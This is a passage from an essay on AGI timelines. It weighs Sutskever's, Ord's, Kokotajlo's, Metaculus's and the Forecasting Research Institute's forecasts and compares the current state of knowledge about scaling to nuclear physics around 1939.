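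Sutskever's criticism is more surprising, because he helped create the systems he thinks are inadequate. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that research now matters most again. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He thought companies might still earn enormous revenues from them, but that nobody yet knew how to build the system he had in mind.

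Sutskever mainly argues that models generalise dramatically worse than people. They need far more examples, and people have to design training exercises for them that a human student would not need. Evolution may have given people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because they already see so well. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and evolution had no time to prepare them for those. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better way of learning in general, and that AI researchers could find it.

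The argument is plausible, although mathematics and programming may rely on older abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning, that evolution did shape. It also does not show that AGI needs to learn as people do. AlphaStar became a StarCraft Grandmaster by practising for longer than any person could in a lifetime. Where a system can practise that much, it can succeed even if it learns inefficiently. Sutskever's point matters most for jobs that provide little data, such as running a company.

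When Patel asked what a better way of learning might be, Sutskever said he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely. He cited humans as proof that "it can be done", but added that neurons may do more computation than people think. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Without knowing the principle he has in mind, nobody outside his company can check that range or explain why it would not take 50 years.

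SSI gave outsiders one more piece of evidence in July 2026. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest after getting rare access to SSI's secret research, and that the deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold. Sutskever said he had research that deserved to be scaled, though SSI had shown no product or public demonstration in two years. Nvidia's engineers presumably saw something they liked, but Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use. In the 1930s an outsider might have heard, correctly, that a respected physicist had assigned a secret patent on a nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty, even though the patent did not identify an element that would work.

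### What forecasters make of it

Ord favors what he calls broad timelines. He thinks it would be overconfident to rely on a narrow range of years when so many well-informed people disagree and many of them are very unsure themselves. In early 2026, Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving more than 25 years later. Ord's 80 percent range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

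Ord gives several reasons for a median as late as 2038. Computing power for AI grew quickly partly because companies raised their budgets and took over chip-making capacity from other uses, and they cannot do either indefinitely. The supply of human writing is also limited, and each year's new books and papers add little to the total. If scaling has not produced AGI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs new concepts. Even a brilliant AI might lack the experience and relationships that senior jobs require, and Ord thinks this could delay it from doing those jobs by anywhere from six months to 20 years.

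The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Together, the two expert figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, the Metaculus community's median forecast for AGI was October 2032.

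| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Median or range |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus community | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Sutskever | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
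| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. The panel's bar is very high, because a single hard-to-automate occupation would delay the date. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which seems to have a clear edge when seen from the valley but not when hikers reach it. He notes that a February 2026 *Nature* article argued that existing systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher, but agrees that people can now reasonably debate whether these systems qualify. As a reader pointed out, his own threshold has the same problem, because people could argue for years about whether an AI could take over the world.

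Ord is right that expert disagreement is a reason for a wide distribution. It is less useful for choosing the middle of that distribution, because no forecaster can calculate how much computing power or how many new ideas AGI still requires.

### Closest to 1939

A reliable trend lets people predict the next point on a curve. A causal theory also explains the curve's shape and predicts what will happen at points nobody has reached. Experimenters at Los Alamos used both in early 1945, when they extended a line through their neutron measurements to find the critical size. This worked because they already knew from the theory of chain reactions which point on the line to look for. OpenAI can extend its curve to a log-perplexity of 0.68, but no theory places AGI anywhere on it.

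| What one can know | What the scaling trend supplies | Closest stage of the bomb's history |
|---|---|---|
| That the effect is possible | Little, since human brains already show that general intelligence is possible | After the Chicago pile, December 1942 |
| The causal principle | A method that keeps improving, without an explanation of which abilities will appear | Spring 1939 |
| The quantities needed | The computing power for a given prediction score, but not for AGI | Before the memorandum of March 1940 |
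| The route, and a test of success | A way to build better predictors, but no agreed list or test | Between 1939 and 1942 |

Overall, 1939 is the best match. Szilard had no working reaction in 1933, while AI researchers have systems that already do a great deal of intellectual work and get better every few months. The 1942 comparison assumes that scaling and practice are enough. That may well be true, and the results of 2026 make it much more likely than it seemed in 2020, but nobody has a calculation like that of the critical mass to support it. Smyth described the chain reaction as it stood in 1940 as neither definitely proven nor definitely disproven, and the same could fairly be said of scaling as a route to AGI.

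The comparison with 1939 is poor in two respects. Physicists then had almost no money, while AI companies have more than the Manhattan Project did. Physicists also knew which measurements would settle their question, such as how many neutrons uranium releases and how many it absorbs. AI researchers have no equivalent measurement, but they could start by predicting the abilities that Pachocki expects to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A correct list, published before anyone trained a model that good, would be evidence that researchers had begun to understand why scaling works.
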